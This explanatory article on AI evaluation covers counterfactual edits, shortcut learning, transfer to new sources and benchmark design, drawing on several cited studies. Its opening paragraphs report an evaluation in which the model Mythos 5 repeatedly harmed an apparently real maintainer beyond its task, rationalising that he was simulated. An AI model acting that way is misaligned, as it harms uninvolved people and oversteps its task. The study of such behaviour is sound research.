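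In the replay, Mythos 5 continued the task from a summary of its earlier work. Järviniemi and colleagues first removed misleading words such as "persona" from the summary, then added up to 16 clarifications stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the evaluation. They ran the model 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. The rate of harmful action didn't fall, and with all 16 clarifications the model took the harmful action in every run.

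Two other results make it unlikely that the model failed to read the edits. When they asked Mythos 5 directly about the situation, its answers became more accurate as they added clarifications. With about four clarifications, it said more often than not that the action would harm a real person and was outside the task. When they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs, so text in the summary could affect what it did.

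The null result is therefore good evidence that, in this situation, telling Mythos 5 that the maintainer was real was not enough to stop it. It doesn't show whether the model accepted the information and acted anyway or rejected it while working on the task. Its reasoning often contained poor arguments that the maintainer was simulated, which Järviniemi and colleagues interpret as "motivated reasoning" in favour of finishing the task. The model's correct answers to direct questions don't settle this, because it gave them in response to a different prompt from the one used for the task.

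The result also doesn't show that the information had no effect. Although all 25 runs were harmful, the true rate could be as low as about 89%. The yes-or-no classification could also miss greater reluctance that didn't change the decision. The maintainer in the replay really was simulated, so a model that suspected this might have had some reason to discount the clarifications. Järviniemi and colleagues think such suspicion had little effect on their main findings about Mythos 5, but they left GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it suspected a simulation so often.

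The firm could borrow the idea of asking the model directly. After changing the arrival date to 2 March, it could ask in a separate prompt when the parcel arrived. If the answer is 5 March, the model missed the edit, and an unchanged classification of "late" reveals little about whether it compares dates. If the answer is 2 March and the model still classifies the parcel as late, the firm has better reason to think that the classification doesn't depend on the date. The wording of the question can affect the result, though. In the AISI replay, several other models also went ahead after answering that a real person would be harmed, but for some of them this mismatch nearly disappeared when they were asked instead whether the maintainer was real.

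### How far an edit result extends

Even a sound edit shows only how the model responds to that particular change. Suppose a model ignores months and compares only the day numbers. When the promised date is 3 March and the arrival date is 5 March, it answers "late". If the firm changes the arrival date to 2 March, the model answers "on time", which shows that its answer depends on the arrival date. If the firm changes it to 28 February instead, the parcel is also early, but the model still answers "late" because 28 is greater than 3. That larger change makes it appear that the answer doesn't depend on the arrival date.

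The result also applies only to the factor the firm changed. If most office notes promise delivery on the 3rd, a model could learn to answer "late" whenever a parcel arrives after the 3rd. Its answer would change with the arrival date but not with the promised date. The firm would have to edit the promised date as well to find this out.

The result also depends on which items are edited and what question the model is asked. If the firm's script can find dates only in the form "5 March", its result covers only notes with dates in that form. Yang and colleagues removed the exam questions where gender was medically relevant, so their result doesn't show how the models use gender when it should affect the diagnosis. And a gender swap changed 87% of one model's answers about whether a patient was male, but the same swap had no detectable effect, beyond that of a paraphrase, on its answers about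 the patient's care.

Finally, an edit shows that the output responds to the evidence, but not how the model gets from the evidence to the output. One model might calculate the days between two dates, while another might have memorised which pairs of dates usually go with "late". If both give the same answers to every edited note, those answers won't let the firm tell the models apart, and the one that memorised pairs may fail on pairs it hasn't seen.

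## Whether passing one test implies passing the other

A firm that has run only one of the two tests may be tempted to infer the result of the other. It might argue from transfer to dependence:

1. The model classifies customers' emails about as well as office notes.
2. The emails follow the same rule for lateness, but their wording and style are different.
3. A shortcut that works in the notes would fail in the emails.
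4. So the model must be using the dates.

Or it might argue from dependence to transfer:

1. When the firm edits the dates in office notes, the model's answers change as they should.
2. So the model applies the rule for lateness to the dates.
3. The same rule applies to the emails.
4. So the model will classify the emails correctly.

The first argument fails if clerks and customers share a habit, because then the third premise is false. The second argument also needs the premise that the model can find and read the dates in emails.

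### Four readers

Four invented models show how far apart the two results can be. Half the texts in each source are about late parcels.

- The *date reader* compares the dates, whatever format they are in.
- The *refund reader* answers "late" if the text contains the word "refund" and "on time" otherwise. The word appears in 90% of texts about late parcels and 10% of the others, in both sources.
- The *office-format reader* compares dates in the form "5 March". If it finds none, it answers "on time". Customers never use that form.
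- The *code reader* answers "late" if it finds an internal code that clerks put on every late note and no other. The code never appears in emails.

| | Accuracy, notes | Accuracy, emails | Pair consistency, notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date reader | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Refund reader | 90% | 90% | 0% |
| Office-format reader | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Code reader | 100% | 50% | 0% |

Of 1,000 emails, 500 are about late parcels. The refund reader gets 900 right, or 90%, because its word appears in 450 of the late-parcel emails and is missing from 450 of the others. No email contains what the office-format reader and the code reader detect, so both always answer "on time" and get 500 right, or 50%.

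To measure pair consistency, the firm edits only the dates in each note, which reverses the correct answer. The refund reader and the code reader give the same answer to both versions, so they never get both right. The other two readers always change their answers to match the new dates.

The refund reader is a counterexample to the first argument, since its accuracy doesn't drop on emails even though it never uses a date. Requiring a higher score wouldn't fix the argument, because the refund reader would score 99% if "refund" appeared in 99% of late texts and 1% of the rest. The office-format reader is a counterexample to the second argument, since it responds correctly to every edit to a note but does no better than guessing on emails.

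### Two narrower inferences that hold

A high score can show that a model uses the dates if the firm knows how accurate a model could be without them. Suppose that with all the dates hidden, the best possible guess about an email would be right 90% of the time. A model that never uses the dates can't beat that, so a model that gets 97% of a large sample right must be using them in at least some emails. But the 90% is hard to establish. The firm can train a model on emails with the dates removed, but a better model might find more clues in the remaining text, so the true limit may be higher than the firm's estimate.

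In the other direction, the firm can edit emails instead of notes. Pair consistency counts a pair as consistent only if the model classified the original correctly, so a pair consistency of 85% on emails means an accuracy of at least 85% on the same emails before editing. The firm can only do this if it has emails to edit.

### When ignoring a shortcut guarantees transfer

Veitch and colleagues prove a more general link for answer-preserving edits, which needs no data from the new domain. Their theorem covers models that are counterfactually invariant to an irrelevant factor Z, and its conditions depend on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text.

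In the *causal* case, the text causes the label. For example, shoppers read a product review and then vote on whether it was helpful. In the *anti-causal* case, the label causes the text, as when a film reviewer decides on a star rating and writes a review that explains it.

In parcel notes, whether the label affects the text or the text affects the label depends on where the label comes from. If it comes from the courier's scanner, the parcel was already late when the clerk wrote the note, and its lateness affected the text. If an annotator reads the finished note and applies the rule, the text causes the label.

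Suppose the labels come from the scanner and most late parcels arrive in the evening. The evening clerk ends every note with "pls chk", and the day clerk never does. Z is the clerk who wrote the note. The shift affects both Z and lateness, so "pls chk" predicts lateness without being evidence of it. Selection can also create this kind of correlation. In an example from Veitch and colleagues, a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do, genre will predict the rating within the dataset.

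If both clerks write dates the same way, the dates belong to the part of the text that the choice of clerk doesn't affect, and "pls chk" belongs to the part it does affect. A model is counterfactually invariant to the clerk exactly when its output depends only on the unaffected part.

Veitch and colleagues call two domains *causally compatible* if they have the same causal structure and the same share of each label, and differ only in the common cause or the selection. A second depot where most late parcels arrive in the morning would qualify. The theorem concerns the invariant model with the lowest expected loss (squared error or cross-entropy) in the first domain. Under its conditions, no other invariant model has a lower expected loss in the second. For the anti-causal case, the proof runs as follows:

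1. The best invariant model predicts P(late | dates), the probability of lateness given the dates.
2. By Bayes' rule, this equals P(dates | late) × P(late) / P(dates).
3. P(late) is the same in both depots, by assumption.
4. P(dates | late) is the same too, because among late parcels the dates don't depend on the shift. This also holds among parcels that are on time.
5. Those quantities determine P(dates), so P(late | dates) is the same in both depots.

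The same steps show that in this case every invariant model is equally accurate in both depots. Suppose the evening clerk writes 80% of the late notes and 20% of the others in the first depot, and these percentages are swapped in the second. A model that looks for "pls chk" falls from 80% accuracy to 20%, while one that gets 95% right from the dates alone stays at 95%.

The causal case needs stronger conditions. The association must be *purely spurious*, meaning that, given Z and the part of the text that Z doesn't affect, the rest of the text provides no more information about the label. The association must also come from selection alone or from a common cause alone. In the second case, the cause's effect on the label must simply add to the text's effect. If the two interacted, the text could relate to the label differently in each domain, and no amount of training on one domain would be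 enough to learn the relation in the other.

This guarantees that performance is stable, not that it is good. A model that always answers "late" is invariant to every factor, and it scores 50% in both depots. The theorem also doesn't cover the move from notes to emails. Customers write dates in different ways, so a late parcel produces different text in an email than in a note. If 90% of emails are about late parcels, the share of each label also changes. The office-format reader is invariant to refunds, codes and clerks but still fails on emails.

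A model can also transfer well without being invariant. Veitch and colleagues give the example of a text with a single feature, which is 1 only when the label and Z are both 1. Whenever the feature is 1, the label is 1 in every domain. But the feature changes with Z, so an invariant model must ignore it and make the same prediction every time. The best invariant model is guaranteed to have the best worst-case performance only under further conditions, including a purely spurious association and at least two possible labels for each value of Z.

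### Checking for invariance without edits

Veitch and colleagues also derive a condition that every invariant model must meet and that a developer can check without editing anything. In the anti-causal case, the model's predictions f(X) must be independent of Z among items with the same label Y:

f(X) ⊥ Z | Y

The firm would check that the model answers "late" equally often for both clerks on the notes about late parcels, and again on the notes about on-time parcels. In the causal case with a common cause and no selection, the condition is f(X) ⊥ Z, so the model must answer "late" equally often for both clerks over all the notes together.

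Meeting the condition doesn't prove invariance. Suppose the day clerk and the evening clerk each wrote 100 notes about late parcels, and the model answers "late" on 90 from each. If somebody rewrote the evening clerk's notes in the day clerk's style, 10 answers might change from "late" to "on time" and 10 from "on time" to "late". The model would still answer "late" 90 times, even though the change in style altered 20 answers. A third clerk, absent from the data, might also have a style that affects the model. An unrecorded common cause of Z and the text can also hide an effect of Z on the output.

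Veitch and colleagues tested the theory by fine-tuning BERT with a penalty for violating one condition or the other. For the first test, they took Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery and added one of two meaningless suffixes to very common words such as "the". They then sampled the reviews so that the suffix predicted whether the rating was high or low. This data is anti-causal. Swapping the suffixes changed as few as 1.4% of the predicted labels with the matching penalty, compared with 2.8% at best with the other penalty.

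In the second test, the shortcut was the review's sentiment, measured by its star rating. The causal task was to predict whether a review had many helpful votes, and the anti-causal task was to predict whether the product had a "Clothing" tag. Veitch and colleagues controlled how often positive sentiment went with one of the two labels, which was 30% of cases in training and as many as 80% in the test sets.

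Ordinary BERT's accuracy fell steeply as the association reversed, and it dropped below chance on the helpfulness task. Models with the matching penalty did better on the shifted test sets but somewhat worse on data like the training set, where the shortcut still helped. Their predictions also changed less when the researchers swapped positive and negative adjectives. On the clothing task, the wrong penalty made models more sensitive to those swaps, so a developer has to know the direction of causation to choose the right penalty.

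These results support the theorem within its conditions. All the reviews came from one site and one product category, so the association changed between training and testing but the writing style did not. For the helpfulness task, the researchers created the association themselves by setting different vote thresholds for positive and negative reviews.

### Why the source is not just another irrelevant factor

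The firm might try to connect the two tests by treating the source as the irrelevant factor and looking for a model that is invariant to it. Veitch and colleagues warn against this. In their setting, Z is a property of each text, such as a review's score, and all its values occur in every domain. E labels the domain a text came from, such as the website. A developer who trains on one source sees only one value of E.

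The same formula can hold for both variables, E and Z. In the anti-causal case, suppose E affects the common cause, as when a change of depot changes which shift receives the late parcels. Then, among items with the same label, the part of the text that Z doesn't affect is independent of both E and Z. Veitch and colleagues call this match "essentially a coincidence". They wouldn't expect the quality of reviews to be the same on every website, so they see no reason to demand invariance to the website.

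If the firm confuses the two, it could miss that the refund reader relies entirely on a shortcut. The reader answers "late" for 90% of late parcels and 10% of the others, in both notes and emails, so its predictions are independent of the source among texts with the same label.

Changing the source of a text also changes more than one factor. If a customer rather than a clerk had described the delivery, the text might have left out the promised date and included a complaint about the driver. Without the promised date, the right answer might be that nobody can tell whether the parcel was late, in which case a good model's output should change.

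### Training that improves accuracy and weakens dependence

*Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) shows the two results moving in opposite directions in a real model. The paper studies *on-policy distillation*, in which a small "student" model writes its own answers and a larger "teacher" model supplies the training signal for each step. The student, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, answered questions about scientific papers from QASPER, a dataset that covers 1,585 papers on language processing. No paper appeared in both the training and test data.

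For each test question, Xu and colleagues changed one fact in the paper so that a different answer became correct, and updated every other mention of it. They reviewed these pairs by hand before testing any model. They also made paraphrased versions and versions with the evidence deleted.

| | Before distillation | After distillation | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, original papers | 49.0% | 52.4% | +3.4 |
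| Accuracy, paraphrased papers | 48.7% | 51.9% | +3.2 |
| Accuracy, edited papers | 44.5% | 39.2% | −5.3 |
| Retention of the old answer | 20.1% | 35.8% | +15.7 |
| Correctly declined, evidence deleted | 22.0% | 14.4% | −7.6 |

The *interaction* measures how differently training affected the edited and the original papers:

(39.2 − 44.5) − (52.4 − 49.0) = −5.3 − 3.4 = −8.7 points

The 95% confidence interval runs from −12.4 to −5.1. A developer who looked only at accuracy on unseen or paraphrased papers would conclude that distillation had simply helped.

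Xu and colleagues calculate retention only over the questions that each model answered correctly from the original paper, so the two percentages refer to different sets of questions. Multiplying each by the model's accuracy on original papers gives the share of all questions for which the student answered correctly and then kept the old answer. That share rose from about 10% before distillation (0.490 × 0.201) to about 19% after it (0.524 × 0.358), so the rise in retention is not a result of the changing set.

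Retention rose most, by about 20 points, in the quarter of questions where the student most strongly favoured the original answer before seeing the paper. It rose by about 5 points in the quarter where that preference was weakest. This suggests that distillation strengthened answers the student already favoured, which are often right on real papers and wrong on edited ones.

Unseen papers from one collection are a weak test of transfer. They all come from the same field, and their questions were collected in the same way, so the result doesn't show how the student would do on, say, legal contracts. But the same pattern appeared on PeerQA, a dataset of questions from peer reviews, where accuracy rose by 2.1 points on the original papers and fell by 2.6 points on the edited ones.

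The two measures don't have to move in opposite directions. When Xu and colleagues showed the teacher, but not the student, which words in the paper determined the answer, the student scored 60.6% on original papers and 52.6% on edited ones. This method requires annotated evidence. They also trained the student on pairs of papers that support different answers to the same question, which recovered about two-thirds of the loss on edited papers and kept 85% of the gain on the originals.

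A model can also improve on held-out prompts while doing worse on edits that should not change the answer. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model by reinforcement learning, with a reward model scoring the quality of its responses. The training prompts came in pairs that differed only in a person's race or gender, which should not have affected the response. Standard training raised the model's reward on held-out prompts that mentioned no such attributes. But it also widened the differences between the model's yes-or-no decisions about different groups on *DiscrimEval*, and AI judges rated its open-ended responses as less even-handed.

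Demir and colleagues trace part of the problem to the reward model, which gave the same response a higher score when the prompt described a white or male person. Their starting model was trained on text with no references to people and was barely helpful, so it began with little bias and could gain much more. The held-out prompts also measure reward on new items rather than accuracy on a new source.

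One alternative training method pushed the model to predict the same next word for both versions of a prompt. The model did well on the yes-or-no and multiple-choice tests but much worse on open-ended responses. So even passing one edit test doesn't guarantee passing another with a different answer format.

### Training on edited examples

If following edits led to transfer, developers could improve transfer by training models on edited pairs. In 2020, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton asked crowdworkers to edit items from SNLI, a natural language inference dataset, so that the correct label changed, and researchers soon tried training on such pairs. A model trained on both versions can't rely on a shortcut that is the same in each, so many expected it to do better on other data.

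Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained the language model RoBERTa on 8,300 of these original and edited items and, separately, on samples of 8,300 ordinary SNLI items. They tested it on MNLI, which has the same task but draws its texts from ten other sources. Adding the edited items to the 1,700 originals improved results, but using the same total number of ordinary items improved them just as much.

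The edited set was less varied, with about 70% as many distinct sequences of two, three or four words. One test added the phrase "and false is not true" after every statement, which leaves the correct answer unchanged. On that test, the model trained on edited data did worse than the one trained on the 1,700 original items.

Joshi and He (2021) offer an explanation in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. Suppose a picture caption mentions two children eating pizza, and an editor changes the statement "the two children are eating" to "the two children are drinking". The verb now determines the label, while "two" appears in both versions with opposite labels. A model trained on many such pairs learns to use verbs and ignore numbers, even though changing "two" to "three" would also make the statement false.

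They analyze a simple linear model. If the edits change every feature that matters, training on them produces the ideal model, which ignores all shortcuts. If the edits change only some of those features, the others look like shortcuts, and the model learns to discount them too. In their setting, with all features scaled alike, this model performs worse than one trained without edits when the edited features carry less than about 77% of the total signal.

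Joshi and He found the same effect in real data. They trained RoBERTa on 1,400 items, either ordinary ones or pairs in which the edit only inserted words, and tested it on items from six kinds of edit:

| Kind of edit in the test items | Trained on ordinary items | Trained on insertions |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting words | 74.9% | 79.3% |
| Deleting words | 65.8% | 69.8% |
| Replacing single words | 75.2% | 67.8% |
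| Replacing phrases | 76.8% | 70.5% |
| Changing numbers or quantities | 74.4% | 66.3% |
| Adding or removing a negation | 69.3% | 55.0% |

If the firm tested the second model only on insertions, it would see an improvement and miss losses of 6 to 14 points on four other kinds of edit.

When the training data combined all the kinds of edit, the effect on MNLI accuracy depended on the model. BERT scored 60.2% after training on edited data and 59.7% after training on ordinary data, a difference well within the variation between runs. RoBERTa, which has had more pretraining, scored 70.0% with edited data and 73.8% with ordinary data. When Joshi and He kept the number of items fixed and added more kinds of edit, accuracy on MNLI rose. The edits also strengthened a known shortcut, treating negation as a sign of contradiction, because crowdworkers often made a statement false by adding "not". On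 MNLI items where a negation word doesn't signal a contradiction, accuracy was 55.7% with edited data and 63.3% without it.

Later work used language models to write more varied examples and got better results. In *CATFOOD* (2023), Sachdeva, Tutek and Gurevych trained RoBERTa to answer questions by selecting words from a passage. They added about 50,000 to 70,000 generated examples to the original training set and tested the model on six other question-answering datasets. The share of exactly correct answers rose by 1.9 to 4.2 points on average, depending on which language model wrote the examples, but it barely rose on NewsQA.

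This study supports the second argument less than it may appear to. Each "counterfactual" is a new question and answer about a different retrieved passage, so it differs from the original in many ways at once. The study also compares only against the original training set, whereas Huang and colleagues found that edits lost their advantage when the amounts of data were equal. Sachdeva and colleagues attribute the gains to variety. However, the least varied examples, which came from an older method that stays close to the original question, raised the average by 2.9 points, about as much as one of the two most varied sets.

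*Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) extends this kind of training to several languages. Training on edits written by a language model generally improved accuracy on edits written by people for SIB200, a topic-classification dataset. The paper describes the human edits as out-of-distribution data, but improvement on them doesn't show that the models would do better on unedited texts from a new source.

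### Whether a held-out source can reveal a shortcut

The first argument assumes that a new source would expose a model that relies on shortcuts. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) concludes that most of the popular benchmarks with new domains probably can't expose such a model.

Models that are more accurate on familiar data are usually more accurate on a new domain too, a pattern called *accuracy on the line*. Some take this to mean that shortcuts do little harm in practice. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that the pattern reflects the choice of test data. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a change of domain to reveal reliance on a shortcut, and show that the pattern disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the datasets they audited still show the pattern, which suggests that the shortcuts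 in them keep working in the new domain.

The refund reader would do well on such a benchmark. If the firm compared it with a model that uses the dates but misreads 15% of texts in both sources, the refund reader would score higher, by 90% to 85%, on both the notes and the emails. Testing on a new source would therefore give the firm no reason to prefer the model that uses the evidence.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a set of chest images in which those that showed a collapsed lung often also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that looked for the tube could miss untreated patients. Images from a second hospital wouldn't expose this flaw if its doctors also insert tubes before taking most of the images. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend looking for events that change these associations, such as a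 pandemic.

An average over a whole test set can also hide these failures. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard benchmarks for groups of items on which accuracy on the line does not hold. The groups they found sometimes made up more than half of the new-domain items, and within these groups, models with higher accuracy on familiar items did worse. A search like this can turn up some groups by chance, but the items in these groups had related content, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

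The line does not reliably detect shortcuts, however, because it can rise even when the training data contain a strong one. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 models on satellite images in which the region predicted the label. With correct labels, the models that did better on familiar images also did better on a standard test set without that planted association. The relation reversed only when the researchers also added many wrong labels and trained until the models memorised those labels.

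A firm with only two or three models can't draw such a plot, but it can count how often "refund" appears in emails about late parcels and in other emails. If the figures are 90% and 10%, as in the notes, testing on the emails can't expose a model that relies on the word. If both are 50%, that model's accuracy will fall to 50%. This check works only for shortcuts that somebody has thought to count, whereas editing the dates exposes the model even if nobody suspects the word.

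## How a benchmark that mixes the two misleads

Neither result implies the other, so a benchmark meant to measure both transfer and dependence needs both tests. Combining them is misleading when the split limits which edits a model can get right, when someone else writes the edited items, when one score merges the two results, or when the score covers different items for different models.

### When the split decides the edit score

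Suppose the firm sorts parcels into "early", "on time" and "late", and its training sources contain no early parcels. It then edits the dates in the held-out emails so that the parcels arrive early. A model that can only output labels from its training data will get every edited email wrong, even if it compares the dates. The firm might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the dates.

*VoxReason* (Geng, 2026) is an example with a rule simple enough to inspect. It has 100 cases about how a speech system should deliver a line. Each case includes the line, some context and labels for the emotion and its intensity. The correct answer is a plan with eight fields, such as pitch, energy and rate. The edited version changes one label, for example from "angry" to "neutral", and the benchmark specifies which fields should change as a result.

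Geng tested a lookup rule that uses only the emotion label. It returns the most common plan for that emotion in the training data. Geng divided the same 100 cases in three ways:

| Split | Original emotion in training | Edited emotion in training | Original plan fields correct | Required changes made | Other fields left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public split | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 | 0.953 | 1.000 | 0.200 |
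| New pairs of emotion and intensity | 24 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 0.958 | 0.000 | 0.667 |
| New emotions | 0 of 32 | 32 of 32 | 0.219 | 1.000 | 0.400 |

The rule is the same in the middle and bottom rows, and it uses only the emotion label. But a developer who saw only the middle row would think that the rule does well on the original cases and ignores the edited label, while the bottom row suggests the opposite. The rule scored 0.000 in the middle row because the training data for that split contained no neutral cases, so it had no plan for "neutral" to look up. In the bottom row, it had a plan for "neutral" but none for the original emotions, "angry" and "calm".

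The scores of 1.000 also make the rule look better than it is. A required change counts if the field changes to its new value, even if the original answer was wrong, so this measure is more lenient than pair consistency. In those two splits, the rule also changed 60% to 80% of the fields that should have stayed the same.

These results come from a deterministic control, not a learned model. The three test sets aren't independent, since any two share between four and eight cases. The results show that a split can produce such a reversal, but not how often this happens with learned models.

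Geng recommends reporting whether the training data included both the original label and the edited one. The firm could also use the same test pairs each time it changes its training sources, and make sure that both answers to each pair occur in training. If it includes pairs with answers missing from training, it should report those pairs separately.

### When the edited half has a different writer

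Suppose clerks wrote the original notes and the firm uses a language model to write the edited versions. The firm's classifier gets 95% of the originals right and 80% of the edited notes. The drop could come from trouble following the new dates or from the wording, because the edited notes also have a new source.

To separate the two, the firm can have the same language model rewrite the original notes without changing their dates. If the classifier gets 82% of those right, then

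95 − 80 = (95 − 82) + (82 − 80) = 13 + 2

Thirteen of the 15 points come from the change of writer and only two from the change of dates.

Bian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating fix reversal*, make a similar separation for software. They study functions with security flaws, each paired with its fixed version. Fixes usually add code, and the fixed version was longer in 81.1% of their training pairs. Flaws are also more common in long functions, so a detector can learn to treat length as a sign of a flaw.

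One detector, CodeBERT, rated the flawed version as more likely to be vulnerable in only 25.8% of the pairs where the fix lengthened the code by more than 15%. Guessing would give 50%. In one example, Bian and colleagues left the flaw in place and added wordless comments as long as the code in the real fix, and CodeBERT's estimate still rose past its alarm threshold. To test the effect of the fix itself, they padded the flawed version to the length of the fixed one before comparing the two. Some detectors still have trouble telling the versions apart at equal length, so length isn't their only problem.

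A difference in writing can also make a model look better than it is, if the style gives away the answer. *MOLDCAST* (Banerjee and Usbeck, 2026) found this in benchmarks for contradiction retrieval, where a system must find passages that contradict a given statement. In two of the benchmarks, GPT-4 had written both the contradictions and the paraphrases that served as wrong results. The benchmarks' creators had removed the human-written originals because a system could easily tell them from GPT-4's text. But GPT-4's contradictions still had a distinctive style, with placeholder names and deflating claims.

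To find out how much this mattered, Banerjee and Usbeck replaced the learned representation of each query with the average over all queries, so that the learned part of the score depended only on the passage. On the benchmark built from HotpotQA, ordinary text similarity scored 0.597 and their system scored 0.957. With the average query, their system still scored 0.940, keeping about 95% of its improvement. An older system, SparseCL, kept 63% of its own. A developer who saw only the 0.957 might think the system was good at comparing queries with passages, when much of the gain was available from the passages alone.

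Banerjee and Usbeck then built a benchmark that treats both halves of each pair alike:

1. They took two human-written versions of a Wikipedia sentence, from before and after a factual edit, where one version supports a claim and the other refutes it. Call these sentences *a* and *b*.
2. They translated both into German and back with the same software, which gave the paraphrases *a′* and *b′*. They kept a pair only if every number and capitalised name survived in both.
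3. They used *a′* as a query for which *b* is the right result and *a* the wrong one. For the query *b′*, *a* is right and *b* is wrong.

Each sentence is therefore the right result for one query and the wrong result for the other. A system that always prefers *b* because of its style can get the first query right but will get the second wrong.

On the older benchmarks, the two systems performed almost equally, averaging 0.857 for MOLDCAST and 0.860 for SparseCL. On the new one, MOLDCAST ranked the contradiction above the wrong result for 39.9% of queries, and SparseCL for 12.1%. Without the individual queries, these figures fell to 12.5% and 1.4%. MOLDCAST's figure stays above zero because a preference for one sentence can still decide the ranking when both sentences are almost equally similar to the query.

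The size of MOLDCAST's lead may not carry over to other contradictions. Its developers also built the benchmark, and 61% of the test queries depend on a changed number, which their system represents especially well. Translation can also change a sentence's meaning in ways a check of numbers and names would miss. But neither problem restores the old shortcut, because each sentence still has both roles.

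*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) applies the same principle to datasets whose two classes were produced differently, by giving both classes the same presentation. For a set of captions, this reduced a simple classifier's AUC from 0.996 to 0.730.

The parcel firm could have one language model write two versions of every note, with the original date in one and the new date in the other. It should also edit as many late notes into on-time notes as on-time notes into late ones. Otherwise any trace that editing leaves in the text would predict the answer.

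### When one number combines both

Suppose one model has an accuracy of 90% on emails and a pair consistency of 50% on edited notes, and another has 50% and 90%. Both average 70%. The firm could use the first to sort emails like those customers write now, but the second is no better than a coin flip on emails if half of them are about late parcels. The harmonic mean, which gives more weight to the lower score, is also the same for both, at 64%.

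The average also combines two measures on which guessing scores differently, 50% for accuracy and 25% for pair consistency. If the firm rescales both so that guessing is 0 and a perfect score is 100, the first model gets 80 for accuracy and 33 for pair consistency, and the second gets 0 and 87. This change of scale alone breaks the tie, giving averages of 57 and 43.

CounterFact, a benchmark for knowledge editing, shows how a combined score works in practice. Here researchers edit a fact stored in the model, not the text it receives, so this isn't a counterfactual edit of an input. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced it to test methods for changing what a model has learned. In one example they make a model treat Pierre Curie's field as medicine instead of physics. They then measure three things:

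- *Edit success* is how often the model finds the new answer more likely than the old one.
- *Paraphrase success* is how often it does so when the prompt has different wording.
- *Specificity* is how often it still prefers the old answer for similar subjects that nobody meant to change, such as other physicists.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. For the language model GPT-2 XL, the results included:

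| Editing method | Edit success | Paraphrase success | Specificity | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Fine-tuning with limited weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

The two kinds of fine-tuning have nearly the same overall score but opposite faults. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model still gives the new fact when the prompt is reworded, but its answers about similar subjects also change. Limiting the weight changes alters fewer of those answers, but the model often reverts to the old fact when the prompt is reworded.

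The harmonic mean does fall sharply when one result is very low. On another model, GPT-J, ordinary fine-tuning scored 10.3 for specificity and 25.5 overall, while a plain average of its three results would have been 69.

But a broken model can still get a middling score. In *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a method called MEMIT to apply 20,877 edits to Llama3-8B one after another. The resulting model scored 50.95, 50.95 and 49.05 on the three measures, or about 50 overall. The unedited model scored 7.18, 9.39 and 89.79, or about 12 overall.

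The heavily edited model had collapsed. Each CounterFact measure compares only two possible answers, so a model that has lost its knowledge is still right about half the time. On ZsRE, a benchmark where the right answer must rank first among all answers, a model edited the same way scored below 1% on all three measures. The unedited model's 12 is a fair score for editing, since it had not been edited, but anyone who read these scores as model quality would rank the collapsed model above it.

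Pooling original and edited items into one test can also hide whether a model tells them apart. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, gave seven language models pairs of flawed and fixed functions from six sets. They calculated F1 as if all the functions were separate items, and also counted the pairs in which each model flagged the flawed function and cleared the fixed one. Over the 42 combinations of model and set, the rank correlation between these two scores was 0.16, while the correlation between F1 and how often a model flagged both functions was 0.86.

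On the largest set, GPT-5.2 had the highest F1 of the seven models, at 0.672, but a program that flagged every function would have scored 0.667. GPT-5.2 flagged both functions in 81.9% of the pairs and judged both correctly in 11.1%. A developer who looked at F1 alone would have chosen a model that flagged nearly every function, whether or not it had been fixed.

To avoid this problem, a benchmark should report transfer and pair consistency separately, each with the score that guessing would get. A knowledge-editing benchmark should report all three parts alongside the overall score, as Liu et al. and Meng et al. do.

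### When an item and its edited twin are separated

Suppose the firm edits each of 1,000 notes once and puts a random 80% of the 2,000 texts in the training set. For about 80% of the test texts, the other version of the same note will be in training. A model may then memorize the original note and its answer. If the edit changed the date so that a late parcel is now on time, the memorized answer is wrong for the edited note, and the firm may underestimate how well the model uses dates in notes it hasn't seen. If the edit only removed an apology, the memorized answer is still right, and the model looks less dependent on apologies than it is.

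The firm can avoid this by dividing the notes before it edits them, or by keeping every version of a note on the same side of the split. *Small Is Enough* (2026) takes the second approach for a system that rewrites text in a user's style. Several inputs in its dataset share the same target paragraph, so it puts them all in either training or evaluation.

To check an existing benchmark, the firm can calculate the share of test items that have a related version in the training set. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a set of pictures of discarded computer hardware, uses this measure for near-duplicate images. The share would be 75% with a random split, and it is zero when each group of near-duplicates stays on one side of the split.

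Related items sometimes form a group too large to keep on one side of a split. *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* (2026) examines an agent that converts code from one database system to another. In the original split, 72% of test items had the same correct output as a training item. A new split reduced this to zero, but most test topics still appear in training, because also grouping items by documentation topic would have put 96% of them in a single group.

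Some benchmarks deliberately put original records and their altered versions in different sets. *Controllable Sequence Editing for Biological and Clinical Trajectories* (2025) puts records of how cells develop in the training and validation sets, and altered versions of those records in the test set. This split suits testing whether a model can generate the altered version of a familiar record. The paper uses another split, which holds out whole groups of starting cells, to test the model on unfamiliar cells.

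### When models are scored on different items

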